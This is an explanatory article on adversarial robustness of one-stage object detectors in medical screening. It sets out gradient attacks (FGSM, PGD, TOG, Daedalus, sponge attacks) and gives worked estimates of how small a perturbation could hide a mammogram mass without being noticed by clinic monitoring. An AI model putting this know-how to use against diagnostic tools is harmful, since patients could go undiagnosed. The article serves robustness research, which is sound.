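# Adversarial robustness of one-stage object detectors in medical image screening

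## Lesion detectors in screening and what an adversarial perturbation is

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a label and a score. In medicine, the boxes mark things a doctor may want to look at again, such as a mass on a mammogram, a nodule on a CT slice or a polyp in colonoscopy video. A one-stage detector produces its boxes and labels in a single pass through the network. The best-known designs are SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), RetinaNet and YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which has more than a dozen versions.

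Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a network still gives correct output after someone has altered the image to make the network fail, usually by an amount too small to notice. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that work on detectors remains relatively limited. That work mostly covers detectors for people, cars and other everyday objects.

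### Screening and the jobs a detector can do

Screening means examining people without symptoms to find disease early, and few of them have it. In breast screening, typically fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer in any given round. A standard examination consists of four images, so screening 1,000 women produces 4,000 images. A detector that draws one false box per ten images will draw about 400 false boxes in this group, in which typically fewer than ten women have cancer.

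A detector can play several roles in screening, and the chance that a person catches its errors differs a good deal between them. In colonoscopy it can be a live aid, drawing boxes on the video while the endoscopist moves the camera. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised a product of this kind, GI Genius, in 2021. In mammography it can act as a second reader, whose marks a radiologist compares with his or her own. It can also triage examinations, so that suspicious ones come first or get more readers. Triage needs one number per examination, and a simple choice is the highest box score. A detector can also be the sole reader, with no human looking at the examinations it passes as normal.

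Regulators authorise a named product for a stated use, whatever network it contains, and publishing a YOLO model in a journal does not give it that authorisation. Counts of published models therefore do not show what screening clinics use. *A Systematic Literature Review of You Only Look Once Architectures* (Sahingoz, Karatas Baydogmus and Kugu, 2026) counted 72 PubMed papers on YOLO in healthcare for 2022 and 159 for 2024, and analysed 93 studies in detail. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were the most common versions. Twenty-nine studies used X-rays, 29 used optical images, 15 used MRI, 14 used CT and seven used ultrasound. The review excluded studies that used only video, so it probably under-counts colonoscopy. Much of this work is unrelated to screening and covers fractures, bleeding in the brain and the tracking of surgical instruments.

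### From mammogram to displayed boxes

The example here is a mammogram with one mass in it. The detector is a research prototype, a RetinaNet that Chatzopoulos and Jodogne trained on a public collection of digitised film mammograms for *Assessing the Impact of Deep Learning Backbones for Mass Detection*.

A full-size mammogram measures around 3,000 by 4,000 pixels. Software first raises the local contrast, which brings out detail in dense tissue. The image then goes through the backbone, a stack of layers that slide small filters across it and pass the results on. The backbone produces feature maps, grids whose cells each hold a list of numbers describing one patch of the breast. The prototype uses maps at three scales. The fine grid suits small masses and precise outlines, while the coarser grids carry more abstract information that helps tell a mass from normal tissue.

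At each cell, the detector starts from a set of template boxes called anchors. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), which introduced RetinaNet for everyday photographs, used nine per cell, in three shapes and three sizes. Two small sub-networks, called heads, process every anchor. The classification head outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class of object, and the regression head outputs four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit any object there. With RetinaNet's original grid, a full-size mammogram would yield about 2.2 million candidate boxes, nearly all of them over normal tissue or empty background.

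Two filters reduce these candidates to a set that a radiologist can review. The first discards every candidate whose score falls below the confidence threshold. Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, sets this threshold at 0.25 in its online demonstration of YOLOv8, so a candidate that scored 0.24 would not be shown even if it sat exactly on a tumour. A medical developer would choose a value by weighing missed lesions against false alarms. The remaining boxes still overlap, because several neighbouring anchors fit the same mass. The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box until it has processed them all. Three boxes on the mass with scores of 0.72, 0.65 and 0.41 might be reduced to the one at 0.72, which then appears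 on the screen.

The large number of empty candidates also causes trouble in training. Each easy background box adds only a small error, but a hundred thousand of them can outweigh the errors from the few boxes that contain an object. Lin and colleagues addressed this by changing the loss, the number that training minimizes. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, the usual loss is −log p. Their focal loss is −(1 − p)^γ · log p, where a larger γ reduces the loss from easy cases more. With γ = 2, a candidate that the network already gets right with p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss.

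A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN uses one part of its network to propose regions that may contain something and another to classify each proposal and refine its box. According to Lin and colleagues, the proposal step cuts the candidates to one or two thousand, whereas a one-stage detector typically has to score roughly 100,000 locations directly. Two-stage designs have usually been slower and more accurate, though RetinaNet closed much of that gap. The difference matters to an attacker because a lesion must pass both the proposal and classification steps to be detected, instead of a single decision. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment on everyday objects in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack.

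### Detectors with and without an objectness score

One-stage detectors also differ in how they encode the absence of an object at a location, and an attack that hides a lesion has to make the detector produce that output.

*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a detector in which each candidate has four box coordinates, a score for every class and a separate objectness score for whether the box contains any object. Training corrects only the objectness score of a candidate that matches no object. The original YOLOv4, YOLOv5 and YOLOX also have an objectness score. At run time, the software multiplies the objectness score by each class score, so a box with objectness 0.8 and a score of 0.9 for "mass" ends up at 0.72. If a perturbation lowers the objectness to 0.2, the product is 0.18 and a threshold of 0.25 removes the box, even though its score for "mass" is still 0.9.

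RetinaNet has class scores but no objectness score. Its training target for background is zero for every class, so hiding a lesion means lowering the class scores. YOLOv8 works the same way. MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv8*, the documentation of an open-source toolbox, describes the removal of the objectness branch and its loss, and includes an architecture diagram drawn from the official code. *Fracture Detection in Pediatric Wrist Trauma X-ray Images Using YOLOv8 Algorithm* (2023), a medical study outside screening, gives the same account. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) says YOLOv8 keeps an objectness score, which looks like a mistake given the code.

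Models with the same YOLO version number can have different designs. Ultralytics' main software package now ships YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 models reworked to do without anchors, while its older separate packages keep the original design, according to the company's Korean-language architecture guide, *YOLO 아키텍처 설명*. If a paper reports an attack on "YOLOv5" without naming the package, the model could therefore have either design.

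The survey *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, updated September 2026) describes YOLO26 and YOLO27 as able to run without NMS, the final filter. The larger YOLO27 models replace the dense grid of candidates with a transformer decoder, which outputs the final boxes directly. An attack that works by confusing NMS would not work on such a model. Medical research has been slow to adopt these newer designs. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 still dominate the studies that Sahingoz and colleagues reviewed, so the pipeline with a threshold and NMS remains the usual one.

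### How to tell whether a detector found the lesion

A predicted box rarely matches the one a radiologist drew exactly, so evaluators need a rule for what counts as a hit. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 50 pixels to the right. The boxes share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. This counts as a hit under the 0.2 threshold that Chatzopoulos and Jodogne use, but under the 0.5 threshold common for everyday photographs, it counts as both a missed mass and a false detection. The looser threshold seems more sensible for radiologists, who only need to know where to look.

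An invented example illustrates the other measures. A detector for a single class, masses, draws seven boxes on ten mammograms that contain four masses in total. Each row of the table corresponds to one box and gives the results when the confidence threshold is set just below that box's score. Sensitivity is the share of the four masses found, and precision is the share of displayed boxes that hit a mass.

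| Score of box | Hits a mass? | Sensitivity | False boxes per image | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0.25 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.50 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | yes | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The FROC (free-response receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against false boxes per image. Here it passes through a sensitivity of 0.50 at no false boxes, 0.75 at 0.1 and 1.00 at 0.3. Average precision is the mean precision over the rows where the detector finds a new mass, which here is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes, so with a single class it is also 0.83.

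An attack can hide a lesion without lowering mAP. Suppose a clinic runs this detector with a threshold of 0.5, and an attacker lowers the score of the fourth box from 0.60 to 0.45. The detector no longer displays the mass, and sensitivity falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Average precision stays at 0.83 because the boxes stay in the same order. Redmon and Farhadi complained in 2018 that mAP depends only on the ranking within each class, and the complaint is a strong one in screening, where the threshold is fixed in advance. A fall in mAP does show that an attack disturbed the detector, but not how many lesions it hid.

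Papers also differ in which mAP they report. Some use a single IoU threshold, and others average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. *Progressive multi-scale learning for lightweight YOLO-based multi-disease detection in chest X-ray* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a YOLOv8 prototype that detects 14 kinds of abnormality. Its mAP is 93.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 70.1% when averaged, and its sensitivity is 92.4%.

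On its FROC curve, the best variant of the mammography prototype finds 80% of masses at 0.38 false boxes per image, 89% at 0.57 and 95% at 1.07. At 0.5 false boxes per image, Chatzopoulos and Jodogne report a sensitivity of 0.87 with their best backbone and 0.74 with the traditional one. The collection of mammograms contains no normal examinations, and Chen and colleagues removed the chest X-rays labelled "no finding". Neither test therefore measures how often its detector would flag a healthy person, and nearly everyone in a screening programme is healthy. If the rate of 1.07 false boxes per image also held for healthy people, a four-image examination would produce about four.

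### What an adversarial perturbation is

Let x be the image, written as a long list of pixel values, and y the correct answer, which for a detector is the list of true boxes with their labels. The loss L(x, y) measures how far the network's output is from y. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, break the loss of a typical detector into three terms, for the class, for the position of the box and for objectness; a model without an objectness score lacks that last term. Training adjusts the weights of the network to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. An adversarial perturbation is the change δ that solves this problem:

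maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any single pixel may change. Experiments on photographs often allow 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, or about 3% of the range. Many mammograms have 12 bits per pixel, and 3% of that range is about 128 grey levels, so a budget is hard to interpret without the intensity scale. It also helps to know where in the pipeline the perturbation is added, because steps such as contrast enhancement act on a perturbation in the stored file but not on one added just before the network's first layer.

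The definition excludes patch attacks, which make large and often visible changes to a small area. It covers any kind of error, since the loss L rises whether a box disappears, moves or changes its label. An attacker who wants a specific failure, such as a deleted box, replaces L with a loss designed to produce it.

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a real network, so attackers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in a 2015 paper on classifiers, takes a single step:

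x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, adding ε to a pixel if brightening it raises the loss and subtracting ε if darkening it does. To a first approximation, the loss then grows by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. Each term may be tiny, but the sum can be large because a full-size mammogram has 12 million pixels and the changes to them all increase the loss.

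This is also why a computed perturbation differs so much from ordinary noise of the same strength. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel. With n pixels of equal influence, the total effect grows like √n for random noise and like n for FGSM. For 12 million pixels, the ratio is about 3,500. The true ratio is smaller because real gradients are uneven, but the cancellation still explains how a detector can cope with a grainy image and fail on one that looks cleaner. Noise, blur, compression and differences between scanners are called natural corruptions because nobody designed them to cause an error.

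FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope, which holds only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Madry and colleagues made a standard test for classifiers, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε = 4 and α = 1, a pixel that starts at 120 can reach 124 in four steps but can go no higher. Attackers often run the procedure several times from random points inside the budget and keep the perturbation that degrades detection most. PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than FGSM, but every step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Even when PGD fails to fool a detector, another perturbation within the budget may succeed.

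Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights, so they are white-box attacks. Winter and colleagues define a white-box attack as one where the attacker knows the architecture, parameter values, training procedure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this and can at most submit images and observe the boxes the detector returns. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, as when an attacker knows that a product runs YOLOv8 but does not have its weights.

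An attacker without the target model's weights can compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and apply it to the target. If the target also fails, the perturbation transfers. This can happen because networks that learn similar tasks may share weaknesses. Attackers try to improve their odds by using several surrogates at once. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker searches for a single δ that optimizes a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses.

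## How a perturbation hides, relabels or invents a lesion

The loss that an attacker raises or lowers is a sum of terms, each penalising a different mistake. The attacker chooses how the detector fails by choosing which term to target and whether to raise or lower it.

### The terms of the loss

YOLOv3 makes a convenient example because its loss has all three terms. For each candidate box i, the network outputs an objectness score Cᵢ, a probability pᵢ(c) for each class c, and the position, width and height of the box. During training, software matches each real object to one candidate. Let tᵢ be 1 for a matched candidate and 0 for every other. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write the loss as the sum of these terms:

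- objectness: −Σᵢ [ tᵢ log Cᵢ + λ₁(1 − tᵢ) log(1 − Cᵢ) ]
- classification: −Σᵢ tᵢ Σ_c [ yᵢ(c) log pᵢ(c) + (1 − yᵢ(c)) log(1 − pᵢ(c)) ]
- localisation: λ₂ Σᵢ tᵢ [ (Δu)² + (Δv)² + (Δ√w)² + (Δ√h)² ]

Here yᵢ(c) is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. In the last line, Δ is the gap between the predicted and the true value, u and v are the coordinates of the box's centre, and w and h are its width and height.

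The factor tᵢ restricts the classification and localisation terms to matched candidates, while the objectness term covers every candidate. RetinaNet and YOLOv8 have no objectness term, and their classification term also covers unmatched candidates.

An attacker can raise the loss for the true answer, which makes the output worse but doesn't control which error occurs. To cause a particular error, the attacker chooses a false answer and lowers the loss for it.

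| Failure | Output that the attacker targets | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Objectness of every candidate on the lesion, or the class scores if the model has no objectness score | Down, until the final score is below the threshold |
| Wrong label | Class scores of the lesion's box | True class down and another class up, with the box kept in place |
| False box | Objectness or class score of a candidate over normal tissue | Up, until the final score is above the threshold |
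| Shifted box | The four box numbers | Away from the lesion, with the scores kept high |

A perturbation cannot relabel a lesion if the detector has only one class, such as "mass". A shifted box changes the number of lesions found only if it moves far enough. For a box 100 pixels square, a sideways shift of 34 pixels brings the IoU below 0.5, and a shift of 67 pixels brings it below 0.2.

### The TOG attacks

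TOG stands for Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient. It is projected gradient descent (PGD) with a false answer y* in place of the true one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y*)) ).

The minus sign is there because the attacker now lowers the loss. Chow and colleagues start from the clean image and take ten steps. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they set ε to 0.031 and α to 0.008, or about 8 and 2 intensity levels on the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit image.

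For the vanishing attack, y* is an empty list, so every tᵢ becomes 0, the classification and localisation terms drop out, and only −λ₁ Σ log(1 − Cᵢ) remains. The network computes each Cᵢ from an unbounded number zᵢ, the logit, through Cᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)). The slope of each remaining term with respect to its logit is λ₁Cᵢ, which is 80 times as large for a candidate with Cᵢ = 0.80 as for one with Cᵢ = 0.01. The attack therefore concentrates on the boxes that would have appeared on the screen, without the attacker having to select them.

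The fabrication attack has two versions. In *TOG*, the attacker increases the full loss measured against the detector's original output, which raises the scores of empty candidate boxes but also lowers those of real objects. In a second paper by the same group, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the attacker instead increases only the objectness loss, computed as if the image contained no objects, so all the scores rise, including those of real objects. Under the second version, a detector may still box the lesion, among many false boxes.

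For the mislabelling attack, y* holds the original boxes with new labels. Chow and colleagues tried two choices of label, the class the network ranked second and the class it ranked last. On a photograph of a person riding a bicycle, the first choice caused the network to label the person a dog and the bicycle a horse, and the second caused it to label both as buses.

The second paper has the fuller results. The table gives mAP in per cent on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Darknet53 and MobileNetV1 are backbones, and SSD300 and SSD512 differ in input size.

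| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Second-ranked label | Last-ranked label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV1 | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |

These figures are similar even though the failures are quite different. Chow and colleagues also counted boxes at different confidence thresholds. Vanishing cut the number sharply at every threshold, fabrication raised it, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged. The two sets of results are fairly strong evidence that an attacker who has the model's weights can choose the type of failure, at least for everyday objects. They are less reliable as a measure of TOG's general strength, since Nguyen and colleagues found a re-implementation much weaker on another YOLOv3.

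The attacker had less control over which wrong label an object received. When the attack targeted the last-ranked class, nearly all objects were mislabeled, but fewer than 80% received the targeted label. In medicine, the second-ranked class seems the more worrying target because it is likely to be plausible, such as "benign mass" for a malignant mass.

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *TOG*, Chow and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They trained it on 12,800 photographs for about eight hours to make objects vanish. It cut the mAP of YOLOv3 with Darknet53 from 83.43% to 14.16%, and that of SSD512 from 79.83% to 46.17%. It is weaker than a tailored attack, but its speed would matter for live video. Adding the pattern takes about 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for a tailored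 vanishing attack.

### Which term does the damage

TOG's name suggests that objectness is the most important loss term to attack. Choi and Tian (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* by attacking one term at a time. Their detector was YOLOv4, whose loss has the same three parts, although its localisation term uses IoU, the distance between box centres and the proportions of the boxes. They used ten steps of PGD, with a step size of 1/255, to increase each term as computed against the true labels. The results below are for KITTI, a driving dataset with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, on which the detector had an mAP of 80.10% without an attack.

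| ε | Localisation only | Classification only | All terms | Objectness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | −1.22 | −0.87 | −42.44 | −42.64 |
| 4/255 | −4.11 | −2.64 | −51.47 | −51.67 |
| 8/255 | −10.66 | −9.59 | −55.48 | −55.83 |

The entries are changes in mAP, in percentage points. Attacking objectness alone lowered mAP as much as attacking all three terms. The pattern was the same on a second image set, traffic scenes from COCO.

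The attack raises the objectness loss for the true answer, which lowers the scores of real objects and raises those of empty candidates. The paper's example images show many false boxes, probably because thousands of candidates are empty and only a few contain an object. The experiment shows that objectness is the sensitive output in YOLOv4, but not that hiding an object is easy. TOG's vanishing attack is better evidence that an attacker can selectively lower objectness.

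The weak result for classification is harder to reconcile with TOG, whose mislabelling attack brought mAP below 4% on VOC with a similar budget. The results may differ because Choi and Tian moved predictions away from the true class, whereas Chow and colleagues moved them towards a chosen wrong one, or because VOC has 20 classes and KITTI only three. Neither experiment separates these explanations, so it is uncertain how easily an attacker could relabel the findings of a lesion detector with two or three classes.

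The weak result is also not evidence that YOLOv8 or RetinaNet is robust, because attacking the classification term in those models is the counterpart of attacking objectness in YOLOv4. Nguyen and colleagues describe vanishing attacks on such models as lowering the class confidence or raising the background score.

### Why attacks on region proposals do not carry over

Several well-known attacks target two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN through their proposal step. In DAG (Dense Adversary Generation), the attacker first loosens non-maximum suppression (NMS) in the proposal network to delete only proposals that overlap another by more than 90%, which leaves many proposals. The attacker then gives each one a random wrong label and adjusts the image to lower the true class's score and raise the wrong one's. In RAP (Robust Adversarial Perturbation), the attacker lowers the proposals' objectness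 scores and makes their boxes less accurate.

Both attacks follow the gradient of a sum over proposals. A one-stage detector has no proposals, so the sum is empty and provides no gradient. UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary), which trains a second network to generate perturbations, has the same limitation because its training loss includes DAG's loss.

An attacker can still compute the perturbation on Faster R-CNN and give the finished image to a one-stage detector. Chow and colleagues tested this on images of everyday objects. DAG lowered Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 3.56% mAP, but the same images lowered YOLOv3 only from 83.43% to 81.21%. RAP's images left YOLOv3 at 81.80%. YOLOv3's lack of proposals probably doesn't fully explain these small drops, because TOG does not depend on proposals and its images from Faster R-CNN still left YOLOv3 at 79.47%. UEA lowered YOLOv3 much further, to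 51.92%. It disrupts the backbone's features, which other detectors may share, but it also changed some pixels by as much as a third of the full range.

The lack of region proposals protects a one-stage detector only from attacks whose formula sums over proposals. TOG sums over the detector's own candidates instead.

### False boxes that survive NMS

To fill the output with false boxes, an attacker needs candidates that pass the confidence threshold and then survive NMS. High scores alone are not enough, since NMS would merge overlapping boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, solved this by making the boxes small as well. For each candidate they lower

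(score − 1)² + (box area / image area)²,

averaged over the candidates of the classes under attack. The first part drives scores up, and the second shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap. At an input size of 416 by 416 pixels, YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidates, and its finest grid has cells 8 pixels wide. Boxes smaller than that, centred in neighbouring cells, do not touch, so NMS keeps them all.

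Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the IoU of every pair of boxes directly, but this took about 2,400 seconds per image, compared with 1,300 for the simpler formula, and succeeded less often. With the simpler formula, at least 90% of the displayed boxes were false in the weakest setting, and up to 99.9% in stronger ones. The test sets were small, with 10 and 100 COCO photographs. The attack also has no fixed ε. It balances the size of the perturbation against its effect, and the strongest settings needed far larger changes, so the percentages are not directly comparable with TOG's.

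*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) used the same weakness to slow a detector down. NMS compares the best remaining box with all the others, so if no boxes overlap, n candidates require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 candidates. The paper gives the worst case as factorial, which looks like an overestimate. The attack uses one universal perturbation, computed from 1,500 driving images. It is optimized to raise the scores of empty candidates to the threshold, shrink their boxes, and preserve the detector's original boxes so that the attack stays unnoticed for longer.

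On YOLO models, the perturbation increased processing time by 45%, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a video test, the rate fell from about 40 frames a second to about 16. The attack adds fewer new boxes when it also tries to keep the original ones. With no weight on keeping them, 19,200 candidates reached non-maximum suppression (NMS) and the detector found 18% of the original objects. With some weight on keeping them, 13,800 candidates reached NMS and the detector found 56%. An attack meant only to slow the detector can therefore also hide objects.

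A delay would matter most in colonoscopy, where a late box could land on a part of the bowel that the camera has already left. This is conjecture, because both flooding attacks were tested on everyday scenes.

### How much change it takes to hide one mass

In an invented example, a YOLOv3-type detector receives a greyscale mammogram shrunk to 416 by 416 pixels, with intensities from 0 to 1. The best box on a mass has an objectness of 0.80 and a class probability of 0.90, so its score is 0.72. The confidence threshold is 0.25, the default Shapira and colleagues used for their YOLO models.

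If the class probability stays at 0.90, the box disappears once objectness falls below 0.25/0.90 = 0.278. The attacker must therefore lower the objectness logit from log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.278/0.722) = −0.96, a drop of about 2.34.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of this logit with respect to pixel i. By the same linear estimate as for FGSM, changes of at most ε can lower the logit by up to ε Σ|gᵢ|. Suppose the absolute gradients sum to 600. Then

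ε ≈ 2.34 / 600 = 0.0039, or about 1/255.

A change of one grey level per pixel would be enough. The figure of 600 is made up, and a real figure would depend on the detector and the image.

The image has 173,056 pixels, so the average gradient is about 0.0035, and changing one pixel by one grey level moves the logit by about 0.000014. The perturbation works because its changes to the pixels all move the logit in the same direction, unlike those of random noise. Two experimental results are consistent with this. TOG's vanishing attack changed about 98% of the pixels, and when Shapira and colleagues replaced their computed pattern with random colours of the same strength, the random colours failed to flood NMS.

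In the same example, hiding the lesion would take a perturbation of only about 0.5/255 at a threshold of 0.50, and about 1.5/255 at a threshold of 0.10. A clinic that lowers its threshold to display weaker candidates makes lesions somewhat harder to hide, but it also sees more false boxes. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, found that attacks on YOLOv8 with everyday objects needed more distortion at lower thresholds to reach the same success rate.

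The linear estimate leaves out curvature. Because the gradients change as the image changes, the attacker may need a larger ε or more steps. Choi and Tian's results suggest that this matters at ordinary budgets. On KITTI, a single step of 8/255 along the objectness gradient lowered the detector's mAP by 27.31 points, while ten smaller steps with a total budget of only 2/255 lowered it by 42.64 points.

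The gradient sum of 600 is also for a single candidate box, and hiding a mass requires suppressing every candidate on it. A neighbouring box might score 0.65, with the same class probability and the same gradient sum. If its gradients agree in sign with those of the first box over 80% of that sum, the perturbation that hides the first box lowers the neighbour's logit by 600 × (0.8 − 0.2) / 255 = 1.41. Hiding the neighbour would take a drop of 1.91, so it keeps a score of about 0.35. Because the first box is no longer there to suppress it, the neighbour survives NMS and appears on the screen. An attacker who targets both boxes together would need a larger ε than the first estimate, but in this example still less than 2/255.

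The estimate also omits factors that would make the attack easier. If the class logit had an equally large gradient sum with the same signs, the objectness and class logits would fall together, and each would need to drop by only about 1.75. That would cut ε to roughly 0.75/255. In a detector with no objectness score, the logit for a class score of 0.72 would need to fall by 2.04.

The attack by Pham and colleagues raises the detector's loss at each step by changing only the pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently draws. It uses the size of each gradient as well as its sign, and stops when no boxes remain or when the image has changed by a set amount. In the worked example, if the box over the mass held 40% of the gradient sum, restricting the changes to that box would raise the estimate for ε from 1/255 to 2.5/255.

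On COCO photographs, with a threshold of 0.50, this attack cut the mAP of the smallest YOLOv8 from 25.04% to 0.06%, the largest from 40.02% to 0.05%, and RetinaNet from 22.90% to 0.30%. The paper includes an objectness term in its loss, which is odd for YOLOv8 because it has no objectness score, but the results at least show that lacking this score did not protect either design. Larger versions of YOLOv8 needed more distortion. In one photograph, the attack removed all the boxes after 90 steps at a threshold of 0.50, but some inaccurate ones remained at 0.25. In another, where an orange overlapped a person, the attack took 580 steps.

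Pham and colleagues measured distortion by the correlation between the changed image and the original, and set no limit on how much any single pixel could change. Their results therefore cannot confirm an ε of 1/255 or 2.5/255, but they do support the direction of the effects: a stricter threshold for hiding, a larger network and crowded boxes all make the attack harder.

### Whether small, faint lesions are easier to hide

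Small or faint lesions are plausibly easier to hide. They often start with a lower score, so the attacker doesn't have to reduce it as much. Suppose a lesion's objectness is 0.39 and its class probability is 0.90, for a score of 0.35. To bring the score down to a detection threshold of 0.25, the objectness logit must fall by only 0.51. With a gradient sum of 600, the estimated ε is about a fifth of a grey level. A small lesion also tends to have fewer candidates for the attacker to suppress.

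But the gradient sum may shrink too if the evidence for a small lesion lies in a few pixels. Once the sum falls to about 130, the faint lesion in this example needs the same 1/255 perturbation as the strong one. Pixels around the lesion also affect the score, which would keep the sum higher. Arithmetic alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

The closest evidence comes from everyday objects. Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations on a group of detectors and tested those perturbations on 26 others. For older designs, including YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, the loss of mAP was 10% to 20% greater for small objects, defined as those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels, than for larger ones. The gap was narrower for newer designs. A mass 200 pixels across on a mammogram 4,000 pixels high would count as small once the image was shrunk to 416 pixels high, because the mass would then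 be about 21 pixels across.

This comparison supports the argument only in part. The attack aimed to change labels, but the mAP for each size group was averaged over IoU thresholds up to 0.95. A 5-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.60 for a 20-pixel box but only to 0.90 for a 100-pixel box, so small objects can lose mAP merely because their boxes move. The comparison also did not test the effect of contrast.

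A large perturbation budget can remove a faint lesion from the image itself. With ε at 8/255, an attacker can darken the lesion by 8 grey levels and brighten its surroundings by 8. If the lesion was only 16 levels brighter than the tissue around it, no visible difference remains. A radiologist could not find it either, and the detector would be right to draw no box. An experiment on faint lesions needs a budget well below their contrast, or it will count erased lesions as failures of the network.

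The idea that small, faint lesions are easier to hide is therefore still a conjecture. A direct test would find the smallest ε that hides each lesion from a lesion detector, then compare lesions that differ in size and contrast but had the same detection score before the perturbation.

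## How a detection failure differs from a classification failure

An image classifier has to answer. In the usual design, a network that sorts mammograms into "cancer" and "no cancer" computes a number zₖ for each class and turns these numbers into scores with the softmax function:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

When a classifier's scores for two classes add up to 1, the higher score is at least 0.5. An attacker can lower the score for "cancer" only by raising the score for "no cancer", and the false answer appears in the output with its score. Some chest X-ray classifiers score each finding separately, so all the scores can be low at once, but they still report a score for every finding on every image.

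A detector returns a list of boxes, which can be empty. If an attack hides a lesion, the output contains no box for that lesion that a reader could question. An empty list is also a very common correct result in screening. In the earlier example, a detector draws 400 false boxes in a group of 1,000 women. If eight of the women have cancer and the detector boxes each tumour on two images, it also draws 16 true boxes. An attack that hid all 16 would lower the total by less than 4%. If false boxes occur independently, chance alone moves the count by about 20 from one such group to the next, so a clinic that tracked the number of boxes would probably miss the change, although it would easily notice an attack that added many more false boxes.

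### Six types of detection error

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts the errors of everyday-object detectors into six types. The table applies its definitions and default thresholds to lesions.

| Type of error | IoU with a real lesion | Label | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.5 or more | Wrong | The lesion, boxed under the wrong name |
| Localisation | 0.1 to 0.5 | Right | A box partly on the lesion |
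| Both | 0.1 to 0.5 | Wrong | A badly placed box with the wrong name |
| Duplicate | 0.5 or more | Right | A second box on the same lesion |
| Background | Under 0.1 | Any | A box where there is no lesion |
| Missed | No box to measure | None | Nothing |

As *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) explains, the missed category in the last row counts real objects, while the other five categories count boxes. One lesion can have several wrongly labelled boxes but can be missed only once, so adding up the rows does not give an error rate.

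The counts also depend on the confidence threshold. Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, applied the six error types to a medical detector and kept every box that scored at least 0.10. At a threshold of 0.25, a parasite whose only box had the wrong label and a score of 0.15 would count as missed instead of misclassified, even though the network had not changed.

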